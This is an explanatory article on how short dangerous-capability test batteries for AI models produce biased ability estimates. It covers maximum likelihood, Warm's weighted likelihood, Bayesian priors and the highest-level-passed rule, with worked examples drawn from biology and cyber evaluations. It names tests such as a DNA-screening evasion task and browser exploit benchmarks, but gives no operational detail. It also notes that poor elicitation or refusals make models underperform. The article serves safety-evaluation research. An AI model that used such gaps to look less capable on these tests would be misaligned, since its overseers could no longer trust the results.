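# Bias in Ability Estimates from Short Dangerous-Capability Tests

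## What a short battery of tests is meant to estimate

Developers of large AI models and a few government institutes test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into a computer network or taking over AI research from people. They give the model a set of tasks, estimate its ability from the results, and compare the estimate with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards or a halt. The set often has only a few tasks, so estimates vary widely around the model's real ability. They may also be biased, meaning that their average over many repetitions of the test would be above or below the real ability. Much of the theory about this bias comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring people's abilities through tests.

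Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built a test in which a model must design DNA fragments that get past this screening and still assemble into a virus. Anthropic reported in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for its September 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5.1, that the model met all five grading criteria for one of ten pathogens. The lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern required success on all ten, so the model fell well short.

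The true ability of a model that passes one of ten tasks could lie anywhere in a wide range, because luck affects the result. A model with a 30 percent chance of passing each task would pass one or none about 15 percent of the time, and a model with a 2 percent chance would pass at least one about 18 percent of the time. The count also does not show whether the tasks are so hard that a single pass is impressive.

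### Items, ability and the logit scale

Psychometricians call each question or task an item, and the set of items a battery. They assume that an unobserved quantity, the latent ability θ, governs how likely the test-taker is to pass each item. The unit of θ is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of passing. Even odds are 0 logits, a one-in-ten chance of passing (odds of 1 to 9) is −2.20 logits, and a nine-in-ten chance is +2.20.

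An item response model is a formula for the chance of passing an item, given the ability of the test-taker and the properties of the item. The simplest is the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of passing equal ability minus difficulty:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model passes it half the time. A model whose ability is one logit above b passes the item 73 percent of the time. If the ten pathogens were all equally hard, passing one of them would suggest an ability about 2.2 logits below their shared difficulty. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between values are meaningful.

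The Rasch model treats all items as equally sharp. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each item, which sets how steeply the chance of passing rises around the item's difficulty:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

A model one logit above the difficulty passes 88 percent of the time when a = 2 and 62 percent when a = 0.5. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, uses aθ − b in the exponent instead, so its b is an intercept and the difficulty as defined here is b/a.

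Anthropic already fits an item response model to a broad collection of benchmarks, not to its biology tests alone. Mythos 5.1 scores 161.98 on the resulting capability index, which is adapted from one by the research organisation Epoch AI and fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130. The 95 percent interval, 158.20 to 169.00, extends nearly twice as far above the estimate as below it and overlaps the intervals of the two preceding models. Anthropic computed the interval by refitting the item response model 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. If the choice of benchmarks changes the estimate this much in a large collection, we should not expect a precise estimate from ten items.

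### What one pass in ten can stand for

A test score can stand for several quantities, and testers easily confuse them. The narrowest is the share of these items passed under this scoring rule, and it depends heavily on the rule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model succeeded on 7 of 10 pathogens in the same screening test, where success meant a viable design that evaded at least one screening method. In September, a design had to meet all five grading criteria. Because the criteria differ, the drop from 7 to 1 does not show that ability fell.

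The tester usually wants to estimate the share the model would pass of all items of the kind, such as every pathogen or every software flaw that might have been in the battery. Jo and Wilson point out that most AI evaluations take this view without stating it. They call it classical test theory, in which an observed score equals a true score plus an error that averages zero. If the items are a random sample of their kind, the share passed is an unbiased estimate of the share the model would pass of all such items, however small the sample. But experts normally pick the items by hand, and they have good reasons to pick unusual ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, accept that a model that scores 60 percent on a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but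 they argue that real attacks do not come from the set.

Latent ability differs from both shares. A model with θ = 0 passes about 10 percent of items at difficulty 2.2 and about 90 percent of items at difficulty −2.2. Its share depends on who chose the items, but its ability is supposed to stay the same, which is why psychometricians use θ. Under the Rasch model, any two test-takers with the same number of passes on the same battery get the same ability estimate. Under the two-parameter model they may not, as Jo and Wilson stress. Suppose a battery has two items of difficulty 0, the first with discrimination 2 and the second with 0.5. If one model passes only the first item and another passes only the second, both score 50 percent, but the ability that makes the result most probable is +0.86 logits for the first model and −0.86 for the second.

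Even when a model's average score matches its true pass rate, the average of the ability estimates calculated from those scores can be wrong. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of passing each of ten equally hard items, and it passes one item the first time it takes the test and three the second time. Its average score is 20 percent, which matches its true pass rate. In logits, the two results are −2.20 and −0.85, which average −1.52, while the true value is −1.39. The average is too low because the logit curve steepens towards 0 and 100 percent, so one pass too few moves the estimate further than one pass too many. Above 50 percent, the same curvature makes the average estimate too high.

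A test run with no passes has no finite logit. A model with a 20 percent chance of passing each item would produce such a run about 11 percent of the time, and a model with a 10 percent chance would do so 35 percent of the time. Dropping these runs doesn't remove the bias. For the model with the 20 percent chance, the logits of the remaining runs average −1.36, which is slightly too high. So even the direction of the bias depends on how the tester handles runs with no passes.

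### Bias, standard error and root mean squared error

Write θ̂ for the estimate and imagine the tester repeating the whole test many times. Three standard definitions follow:

- Bias is the average of θ̂ minus the true θ. Negative bias understates ability.
- Standard error is the standard deviation of θ̂ over the repetitions, its random scatter.
- Root mean squared error is the square root of the average of (θ̂ − θ)², and it equals √(bias² + standard error²).

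For ten equally hard items under the Rasch model, the usual large-sample approximation gives a standard error of 0.63 logits if the model passes half of them and 1.05 if it passes one. Random error this large tends to outweigh bias. For example, an estimator that runs 0.3 logits low with a standard error of 0.8 has a root mean squared error of 0.85, and removing the bias completely would lower that only to 0.80. Bias still deserves separate attention because a developer applies the same battery and formula to one model after another, and the bias remains after random errors average out over many models.

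Selecting among results can also bias an estimate. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one of Anthropic's virology tasks, and Anthropic regards any score above 0.80 as notable. The company tested several snapshots of the model (versions saved during training) and reported the highest score as an estimate of the model's ceiling. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be above the true score. With three equally able snapshots and normally distributed errors, the excess would average about 0.85 standard errors. Reporting the highest score errs on the side of caution, presumably on purpose, but a margin of 0.002 is too small to be strong evidence that the true score is above or below 0.80.

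Several formulas can turn a battery's results into an ability estimate. The maximum likelihood estimate is the ability under which the observed results are most probable. The weighted likelihood estimate, developed by the psychometrician Thomas Warm, removes the largest term of maximum likelihood's bias. A Bayesian estimate combines the results with a prior assumption about the model's likely ability and takes the mean or mode of the resulting distribution. The highest-level-passed rule, the crudest of these, sets a model's ability at the level of the hardest test it passed.

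### How short current batteries are

Test batteries in 2026 vary widely in size. Anthropic's automated biological-weapons tests of Mythos 5.1 included two long virology tasks, the ten pathogens of the screening test and one RNA design task. Its cyber tests were much larger. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty. The institute also runs simulated network intrusions, each of which is one long task.

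| Test | Source | Distinct items | Runs per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA sequence design | Anthropic | 1 | 8 |
| Simulated corporate network intrusion (32 steps) | Digital Watch | 1 | 10 |
| ExploitBench: flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser | Anthropic | 41 | 5 in each of two set-ups |
| Firefox 147: exploits built from browser crashes | Anthropic | 50 | 5 |

Test batteries are short partly because tests are expensive to run. Each attempt at the RNA task had a budget of two hours, a graphics processor and a million tokens, and an outside company graded the output. Evaluators also have limited access to models. METR, an independent evaluator, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and ran three tasks or benchmarks of its own to supplement what Anthropic told it.

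Repeated runs are a poor substitute for items. If the aim is the share on all items of the kind, the squared standard error is roughly

s²/n + w²/(nk)

where n is the number of items, k the number of runs on each, s the standard deviation of the pass chance between items, and w the typical scatter between runs on the same item. More runs shrink only the right-hand term. Suppose s is 0.3, a guess but not an extreme one. Two items then leave a standard error of at least 21 percentage points, however often the tester repeats them, and 41 items leave about 5. Eight attempts at one RNA task measure that task well and sequence design in general rather badly.

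The 32 steps of the network intrusion test don't count as independent items, because a model stuck at an early step may never get to try the later ones. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts.

Developers use these scores as indirect evidence of whether a model has reached a capability threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind maps each threshold to a measurable score and uses low scores to argue that a model lacks the capability. Anthropic calls its automated biology tests necessary but not sufficient, and adds exercises with human experts. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reports that the company relied on expert assessments as well as test results when it concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities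 in its model Astra.

### Errors that more items do not shrink

The bias that comes from the bend in the logit curve is a finite-sample bias: it fades as the battery grows, for maximum likelihood roughly in proportion to 1/n. Two other errors stay where they are. One can write the average error of an ability estimate, loosely, as

average error ≈ c/n + v − u

where c/n is the finite-sample bias, v is the error from items that measure the wrong thing, and u is the ability that the test failed to draw out. Going from ten items to a hundred cuts the finite-sample bias to about a tenth and leaves v and u alone.

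*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of test items that measure the wrong thing. A tester wants to know whether a model can discover new software flaws, and gives it code with a known flaw that it must exploit to reach a hidden piece of text. The model may recall the solution if the flaw was in its training data, or look the flaw up online if it was not. If the tester cuts the internet connection, the test no longer resembles a real attack, because real attackers have internet access. Using a thousand such items would make the estimate very precise, but it would still not measure the ability to find new flaws.

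Anthropic warns that the screening test's automatic grader may reject workable designs and pass designs that would never yield a functioning virus, and it plans to retire the test. So v can be positive or negative, and nobody knows which it is for the one pathogen in ten.

Failure to draw out a model's ability has a more predictable effect: it usually lowers the estimate. Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of a class of memory flaws on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, the same model exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The increase from 5 to 71 percent is 3.8 logits, several times the standard error of a ten-item battery. A recent test showed a smaller gap. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 captured an average of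 11.80 of 16 markers of progress when left alone, and 12.61 when the test software prompted it to continue each time it stopped early.

Adding items does not remove errors caused by the set-up, because all the items share it. Jo and Wilson add terms to the classical model for question phrasing, settings such as the randomness of the AI's output, and context such as the system prompt. Quirks of phrasing may cancel out over many questions, but a poor system prompt or weak scaffolding lowers scores on every item. Refusals do the same, which is why Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on an early version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

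Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests establish lower bounds on what a model can do and never upper bounds. The claim about upper bounds seems right, but the claim about lower bounds needs some care when the quantity being estimated is θ. A genuine pass proves that the model can do that task at least sometimes, but luck can still make an estimate of its ability too high. For example, a model with a 10 percent chance of passing each of ten items will pass three or more about 7 percent of the time.

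## Mathematical theory: maximum likelihood and its corrections

The simplest battery to analyse has n items of equal difficulty. Set the zero of the ability scale at that difficulty, so that a model of ability θ passes any one item with probability P = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and assume that luck on one item has no bearing on the next. The probability of a particular set of results with K passes is then

P^K × (1 − P)^(n−K)

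The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ at which this expression is largest. Its logarithm peaks at the same place and has a simple slope with respect to θ, namely K − nP. The slope reaches zero when nP = K, which is when the expected number of passes equals the observed number. Solving for θ gives

θ̂ = ln(K/(n − K))

If the items all have difficulty b instead of zero, the tester adds b to the result. When Rasch items differ in difficulty, the estimate is still the ability at which the expected number of passes equals K, but the tester has to find it numerically. Evaluators of language models also use the simple formula. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), which presents a method for ranking language models, defines a model's ability as the log-odds of its average score.

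### Scores of zero and n

A model that passes nothing has K = 0, so the slope is −nP, which is negative at every θ. Lowering the estimate therefore always improves the fit, and the maximum likelihood estimate is minus infinity. A perfect score gives plus infinity for the same reason.

Software may report infinite estimates as finite numbers. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, estimated the strength of American basketball teams from 262 games with a formula of the same type as the Rasch model. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, so their maximum likelihood estimate was minus infinity, with an infinite standard error. The standard routine in the statistics program R instead put them at −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97 and no warning. With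 those numbers, the usual significance test would have given no evidence that the 76ers were weaker than the Spurs, who had won 13 of 17.

Testers therefore need a convention for extreme scores, and one of several in use is to drop them. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out one infinite estimate and summarises the remaining 1,253, each for one model in one subject. Leaving out so small a share can hardly matter. The omissions are more serious in *Robust estimation of the latent trait in graded response models*, a simulation study that does not report bias where an estimator failed to produce an estimate in 30 percent or more of cases. Most of these gaps are for maximum likelihood at abilities of ±1.5 or beyond, where its bias would be of most interest.

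Another convention is to cap the estimate. *The use of cognitive ability measures as explanatory variables in regression analysis* gives a reason for a cap near −4: in practice, test data cannot distinguish abilities below about −4. This seems fair, since on ten items of difficulty zero, a model at −4 would fail every item 83 percent of the time and a model at −6 would do so 98 percent of the time.

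Software can also impose a cap by accident. *ZPD Detector* (2026), a method for choosing training examples for language models, finds a model's ability by searching between 30 logits below the easiest item and 30 above the hardest. This range is wide enough not to affect the estimate for any score strictly between zero and n. But for a zero score on ten items of difficulty zero, the search would return −15 if it stopped as soon as the predicted score was within one item of the actual score, and about −30 if it ran until the estimate settled. Zero scores will be rare for this method, which works with thousands of questions at a time, but they will be common on a ten-item battery.

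### Lord's formula for the bias

Even with extreme scores set aside, the bend in the logit curve biases the maximum likelihood estimate, and a short calculation gives the approximate size. The share passed, K/n, is correct on average and has variance P(1 − P)/n. When a quantity varies and is then put through a curve, the average result differs from the curve's value at the average by about half the curvature times the variance. The curvature of the logit at P is (2P − 1)/(P²(1 − P)²), so

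bias ≈ (2P − 1) / (2nP(1 − P))

The bias is negative when P is below one half and positive when it is above, so it pushes the estimate away from the items' difficulty. With ten items, the formula gives −0.10 logits at P = 0.3, −0.19 at P = 0.2, −0.44 at P = 0.1 and −0.95 at P = 0.05. A battery that is too hard for a model therefore biases its ability estimate downward, which is the unsafe direction for a test of dangerous capabilities.

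This is a special case of a result that the psychometrician Frederic Lord obtained for items of any difficulty. Lord (1983), in *Unbiased estimators of ability parameters, of their variance*, gives the usual reference for it. For Rasch items it reads

bias ≈ −J / (2I²)

where I is the sum of Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) over the items and J is the sum of Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)(1 − 2Pᵢ). Statisticians call I the test information. It measures how sharply the battery distinguishes between neighbouring abilities, and 1/√I is the large-sample standard error. J is the rate at which I changes as ability rises. The bias is therefore zero where the information peaks, which is usually somewhere among the bulk of the items. dexter's *Hot on the trail of Warm* (2020), a blog post from the developers of a software package for analysing tests, derives the formula step by step. A reader who follows it should know that its simplified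 version for equally hard items leaves out the division by P(1 − P). For ten items at P = 0.1 that would give a bias of −0.04 instead of −0.44.

One limit of Lord's formula that matters for short batteries is that its first-order term approximates an average that, strictly, does not exist. A zero score always has some chance of occurring, and it gives an infinite estimate, which makes the average infinite. At P = 0.1, this is a technicality for a 100-item test, where a zero score occurs about once in 38,000 tests, but a zero score occurs in more than a third of ten-item tests.

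The other limit is that the item parameters may not be known. Lord warned in an earlier report, *Unbiased Estimators of Ability Parameters, and of Their Parallel-Forms Reliability* (1981), that his formulas assume known item parameters and are not adequate when the tester estimates difficulties and abilities from the same data. For a new set of ten dangerous-capability tasks, the difficulties will often be expert guesses or estimates from a handful of earlier models. If all ten difficulties are half a logit too low, every model's ability estimate will be too low by the same amount, and none of the corrections below will remove this error.

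### Warm's weighted likelihood estimate

The simplest correction is to calculate the bias and subtract it from the estimate. For one pass in ten, this changes the maximum likelihood estimate from −2.20 to −1.75. The method fails when there are no passes, because the maximum likelihood estimate is then negative infinity.

Thomas Warm's dissertation, *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of ability in item response theory*, offered a way to prevent the bias instead of subtracting it afterwards. Warm multiplied the likelihood by a weight before maximizing it. For the Rasch model, the right weight is √I, where I is the test information. When the items are equally hard, I is greatest at P = ½, so the weight pulls the estimate towards the items' difficulty, in the opposite direction to the bias.

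Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, sets out a single equation that covers maximum likelihood, Warm's estimate and the Bayesian posterior mode. For Rasch items it reduces to

K − ΣPᵢ + r = 0

Maximum likelihood has r = 0, and Warm's estimate has r = J/(2I). When all items are equally hard, J/(2I) is simply ½ − P, and the equation becomes K + ½ = (n + 1)P. The solution is

θ̂ = ln((K + ½)/(n − K + ½))

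The correction is like adding an eleventh item to a ten-item test and awarding half a pass on it. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed adding the same half in 1956, according to dexter.

Zero passes in ten now give an ability estimate of −3.04, one pass gives −1.85 and ten passes give +3.04. Kosmidis and Firth proved that estimates of this kind are always finite in a broad class of models that includes this one, and that the fitted chances of passing are closer to 50 percent than under maximum likelihood. They also point out a side effect, which is that some true abilities lie outside every confidence interval a battery can produce, because it has only a few possible scores. With ten equally hard items, the lowest of the usual 95 percent intervals runs from −6.02 to −0.07 and the highest from +0.07 to +6.02, so none would contain a true ability of +7.

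### Bayesian estimates and the pull of the prior

A Bayesian tester multiplies the likelihood by the prior, the assumed distribution of abilities, and takes the mode (the peak) or the mean of the result, the posterior. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In Sinharay's equation, r is then the slope of the logarithm of the prior, (μ − θ)/σ², and the mode solves

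K − nP + (μ − θ)/σ² = 0

The last term pulls the estimate towards μ, and the pull grows with the estimate's distance from μ. When σ = 1, the equation depends on K and μ only through their sum, so lowering the prior mean by two logits changes the mode as much as removing two passes. This matters when deciding whether to centre a prior on last year's models. Nine passes in ten give a mode of +1.24 if the prior is centred on the items' difficulty, but only +0.58 if it is centred two logits lower.

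The more information the battery provides, the less the prior affects the estimate. Ten items with P = 0.1 have I = 0.9, while a normal prior with σ = 1 contributes 1, so the prior carries slightly more weight than all ten results together. A hundred such items would outweigh the prior nine to one. Sinharay notes that maximum likelihood, Warm's estimate and both Bayesian estimates converge as a test gets longer, but with ten hard items they are far apart.

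Warm's estimate is formally a posterior mode too, with a prior proportional to √I, known as the Jeffreys prior. This prior depends only on the items, while a normal prior expresses a belief about the model. Warm objected that Bayesians would have to use different priors for two groups whose ability distributions were known to differ, even if both groups took the same test. Leaving out such beliefs seems an advantage for a safety test, because a developer's belief that its new model is probably safe should not count as evidence that it is.

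### Ten hard items, worked exactly

In this example, a model has a 10 percent chance of passing each of ten equally hard items, so its true ability is −2.20. It passes no items in 35 percent of tests, one in 39 percent, two in 19 percent, three in 6 percent and more than three in 1 percent. The figures below are exact sums over the eleven possible scores and do not come from a published study. Perfect scores occur once in ten billion tests, too rarely to affect the figures. The second row uses Linacre's convention, which scores a zero as 0.3 of a pass. The last two rows use a prior centred at the items' difficulty, with a standard deviation of 1.

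| Estimator | Estimate for zero passes | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, capped at −4 | −4.00 | −0.37 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| Maximum likelihood, zero counted as 0.3 passes | −3.48 | −0.19 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Maximum likelihood, capped at −3 | −3.00 | −0.02 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Maximum likelihood, zero scores dropped | none | +0.40 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
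| Weighted likelihood | −3.04 | +0.14 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Posterior mean | −1.71 | +0.87 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Posterior mode | −1.63 | +0.94 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

The first four rows differ only in how they treat zero scores. Scores of one or more contribute −1.17 to the average estimate, and zero scores contribute 0.349 times the value the tester assigns them. With a cap of −4 the average is −2.57, which is 0.37 too low. With a cap of −3 it is −2.22, almost exactly right. If the tester drops the zero scores, the average of the rest is −1.80, which is 0.40 too high. The sign of the bias therefore depends on the convention for extreme scores. A software limit of −15 would make the bias −4.21. Lord's formula gives a bias of −0.44 for the same battery, which is close to the bias with a cap of −4, but largely by coincidence.

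The cap that removes the bias depends on the model's true ability, so the tester would have to know that ability to choose the cap. For the model here, whose true ability is −2.20, the bias is zero at a cap of about −2.94, which is close to −3. But a cap of −3 gives a bias of −0.15 for a model with a 20 percent chance of passing each item and +0.34 for one with a 5 percent chance.

Weighted likelihood does not depend on an arbitrary cap, but it is still biased, by +0.01 at a 20 percent chance of passing, +0.14 at 10 percent and +0.44 at 5 percent. Warm removed the bias term that is largest in long tests, but the remaining terms are not small when a model's expected number of passes is one or fewer.

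The Bayesian estimates vary the least by far, but they are also by far the most biased. Their errors come from a prior centred 2.2 logits above the model's true ability. Centring the same prior on the true ability, −2.20, reduces the bias of the mode to −0.05. In practice, testers can't do this because they don't know the true ability before the test.

### A strong model on easy items

The Rasch model is symmetrical, so the results above hold in reverse for an AI model with a 90 percent chance of passing each of ten items, which has a true ability of +2.20 logits. On average, maximum likelihood with a cap of +4 overstates this ability by 0.37 logits, and weighted likelihood understates it by 0.14. The posterior mode understates it by 0.94 because the prior pulls the estimate down towards the items' difficulty.

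This case is more worrying for safety than the first because the prior makes a strong model look weaker, and the error grows with the model's ability. When the same prior makes a weak model look stronger, it leads to unnecessary caution. Weighted likelihood also underestimates ability when it is further above the item difficulty, because the estimate cannot exceed +3.04 on ten items of difficulty zero. A model with a true ability of +5 would get an average estimate of +2.97, about two logits too low. Maximum likelihood without a cap would return plus infinity in 94 percent of such tests, which is useless as an estimate but shows that the battery was too easy.

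Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, found a similar spread when reanalysing real answers to the LSAT, the American law school admission test, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means mastery of everything in the domain. The same perfect score gave an ability estimate of 67, 75 or 100 percent of mastery, depending on the estimator.

### Whether the bias matters beside the scatter

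Most of the biases in the table are well below the large-sample standard error of 1.05 logits for such a battery, and some psychometricians have concluded that correcting them is hardly worth the trouble. For example, Linacre (2007), in *Warm's Mean Weighted Likelihood Estimates (WLE) of Rasch Measures*, observes that Warm's estimates usually differ from maximum likelihood estimates by less than the standard error, and that the practical implications are unclear.

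Linacre (2009), in *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction*, then calculated the exact bias for a test of 25 items spaced 0.2 logits apart, by weighting all 33,554,432 possible patterns of passes and fails. He replaced scores of 0 and 25 with 0.3 and 24.7. The largest correction was 0.23 logits, for a test-taker 3.6 logits from the centre of the test, compared with a standard error of about 0.5 over most of the range. Within 2 logits of the centre, the bias stayed below 0.1, which Linacre called negligible. He also found that the correction works for tests of seven items or more.

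For maximum likelihood, this objection largely holds even on ten hard items. With a cap of −4, removing all the bias would lower the root mean squared error only from 1.19 to 1.13. More generally, as dexter explains, the squared standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the squared bias in proportion to 1/n², so scatter dominates the error as the battery grows, and a biased estimator can be the better choice if it scatters less.

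But Linacre's test had 25 items centred within reach of most test-takers, and he did not examine estimates that rely on a prior. In the ten-item example, bias accounts for nearly nine tenths of the posterior mode's mean squared error. The standard error of 1.05 is also a poor guide to the actual scatter, which ranges from 0.34 to 1.13 depending on the estimator. A tester who compares the posterior mode's bias of 0.94 with that standard error will think the two are similar in size, when the bias is almost three times the estimator's actual scatter of 0.34.

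Averaging estimates over more models also reduces scatter but not bias. Suppose a developer tests ten models, all with a true ability of −2.20, and sets −4 as the lowest allowed maximum likelihood estimate. The standard error of the average estimate is then 0.36, about as large as the bias of −0.37. With forty models, the standard error falls to 0.18 but the bias is still −0.37, enough to shift a trend line. For a decision about a single model, scatter remains the bigger concern, and how often either error would lead to a model being wrongly cleared depends on the threshold.

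### What guessing does to the estimate

All of this assumes that a model without the ability fails. On a multiple-choice question with four options, it passes a quarter of the time. The three-parameter model allows for this with a floor γ under the chance of passing:

P(pass) = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Choi describes γ as the success owed to the format of the response rather than to the trait. For n equally hard items with a = 1 and b = 0, the maximum likelihood estimate becomes

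θ̂ = ln((K − nγ)/(n − K))

This estimate is finite only if K is greater than nγ, the score expected from pure guessing, and less than n. When K is at or below nγ, the estimate is minus infinity. On ten four-option questions, zero, one or two passes give minus infinity, and three passes give −2.64.

A model with a true ability of −2.20 would pass each of these questions 32.5 percent of the time. In 32 percent of tests, it would score two or fewer and get an estimate of minus infinity. A model that knew nothing would get a finite estimate by luck in 47 percent of tests, so a result is weak evidence of which of the two took the test. At −2.20, the large-sample standard error is 2.19 logits, twice its value for items without a floor, and the first-order bias is −1.93 instead of −0.44. The approximation is unreliable for the size of a bias this large, but the bias is clearly negative.

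Ignoring the floor creates the opposite error. On multiple-choice items, a model with a true ability of −2.20 has an expected score of 32.5 percent, which the plain formula ln(K/(n − K)) converts to an estimate of −0.73. This overestimates the model's ability by about 1.5 logits, and adding more questions of the same kind does not remove the error.

Guessing also creates a difference between Warm's estimate and the posterior mode under the Jeffreys prior, which are equal under the Rasch model. *On the Relationships Between Jeffreys Modal and Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability* (Magis and Raîche, 2025) compares the two, and the mode is larger under the three-parameter model. Testers who use software for "bias-reduced" estimates on multiple-choice items therefore need to know which one it computes. TheDIFFERENCE matters less for open-ended tasks such as writing a working exploit, because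 a model is very unlikely to complete one by chance.

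## Mathematical theory: the highest level passed and other scoring rules

Statements about what AI models can do often name the hardest task that any model has completed. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that models reached apprentice level on cyber tasks in 2023 and started completing expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience, in 2025. *FrontierCyber* presents hacking challenges on real software and devices from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. The paper defines a model's capability as the highest difficulty level it can reach. The highest-level-passed rule turns this idea into a number, and testers can apply it without a likelihood or any software.

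Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, calculated the size of this rule's error under some strong assumptions. They place all tests on one scale of danger and give each model a true level y on it. A model always fails tests above its true level and may pass or fail those below it. The detection rate r(u) is the density of its passes around each level u. With a rate of 2, for example, a model passes two tests per level on average. The estimate ŷ is the highest level at which the model passed any test.

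### Why the rule falls short of the true level

For the estimate to be no higher than some level x, the model must pass nothing between x and its true level y. Cut that stretch into thin slices of width du. The model passes nothing in a slice with probability 1 − r(u)du, and if the slices are independent, multiplying these probabilities together gives

P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

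If the detection rate is a constant k, this becomes e^−k(y − x). The shortfall y − ŷ then follows an exponential distribution, cut off at y because the estimate cannot go below zero. Averaging it gives

bias = −(1 − e^−ky) / k

The shortfall grows with the model's level at first and soon settles, so the bias tends to −1/k. The shortfall is then half a level when k = 2 and two levels when k = 0.5.

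In Bova and colleagues' model, the estimate can never exceed the true level, so the rule understates ability. They call this bias positive, but it is negative under their own formula, which is the standard definition of bias. They evidently mean the size of the gap, since they later describe such estimates as biased downward.

If the tests are evenly spaced and a model passes half of those below its level, the rate k is about 0.69 times the number of tests per level. On a scale with ten levels, k = 2 would take about 29 tests and k = 0.5 about seven, so a short battery can easily produce a bias of two levels.

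The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so the scatter of the estimate is also about 1/k, and the bias stays as large as the scatter however many tests there are. With maximum likelihood under the Rasch model, by contrast, scatter outweighs bias in a longer battery.

### How late testers notice a crossing

Bova and colleagues also ask how long it takes to notice that models have crossed a capability threshold. They set the threshold at level 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and let the danger rise by one level per time step. Testers notice the crossing when a model first passes a test above level 5. The average lag in the table counts only the cases in which testers notice the crossing. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 per level reproduce the published numbers.

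| Testing | Rate 2: never noticed | Rate 2: average lag | Rate 0.5: never noticed | Rate 0.5: average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even up to level 10 | almost 0 | 0.5 | just under 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 | about 0.1 | just under 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.27 |

The chance of 0.4 follows from the expected number of passes. Between levels 5 and 6, a model at the lower rate passes 0.5 tests on average. The four levels above add 0.1 each, for a total of 0.9, so the chance of no pass is e^−0.9, or 0.41. The average lag of 1.27 is lower than 1.5 only because sparser testing above level 6 turns most late detections into crossings that nobody notices, which the average excludes.

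Moving the threshold into the thinly tested range makes a missed crossing much more likely. Bova and colleagues report a chance above 80 percent of missing the crossing altogether, even for the developer with the higher rate below level 6. A threshold at level 8 would give 82 percent, because the expected number of passes above that level is only 0.2.

The paper also considers the reverse, with thin testing up to level 6 and dense testing above. Testers then have a good chance of noticing the crossing eventually, but they get little warning. By the formula above, the average estimate for a model that has just reached level 5 would be only 1.1. The paper advises splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current estimated level and tests of more severe dangers. This seems sensible, but it assumes that testers know roughly where the current level is, and their estimate of it would tend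 to be too low.

The lags depend on an assumption about retesting. In the paper, a test that one model fails stays failed for later models, so only tests between the old level and the new one add information. If each new model instead got a fresh chance on every test, testers would notice sooner that a model had crossed the threshold. Suppose the rate is 0.5 and a developer tests three models, at one, two and three levels above the threshold. The chance that none of them passes a test above the threshold is 22 percent if old failures persist and 5 percent if every result is fresh. Real batteries probably fall between these cases, because some failures reflect a lasting weakness and others are bad luck.

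Bova and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their model. They treat danger as a single dimension, although the worst risks may come from combinations of capabilities, and they assume there are no false passes. They chose the numbers for illustration and did not fit the model to any real battery. They considered tests by METR and by Apollo Research, another evaluator, and concluded that detection rates are hard to infer from such results, partly because false passes do occur in practice and partly because a test's failure rate can change as AI models improve.

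### The rule is sometimes the maximum likelihood estimate

In the model of Bova and colleagues, the highest level passed gives the same ability estimate as maximum likelihood.

Suppose a model has passed tests at several levels. A true level below the highest pass has a likelihood of zero, because the model could not then have passed that test. For any true level y at or above the highest pass, the likelihood is proportional to

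exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from 0 to y

This falls as y rises, because a higher true level means more tests the model could have passed but didn't. The likelihood is therefore greatest at the highest level passed. The only exception is when the battery has no tests just above that level. Then r is zero and the likelihood is flat across the gap, so the rule gives the lowest of several equally good values.

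Whether the rule of thumb differs from maximum likelihood depends on the response model. The maximum likelihood estimate depends only on the number of passes under the Rasch model, and only on the highest pass under the no-false-pass model with a known detection rate. A tester who argues for either method is therefore assuming something about how models pass and fail.

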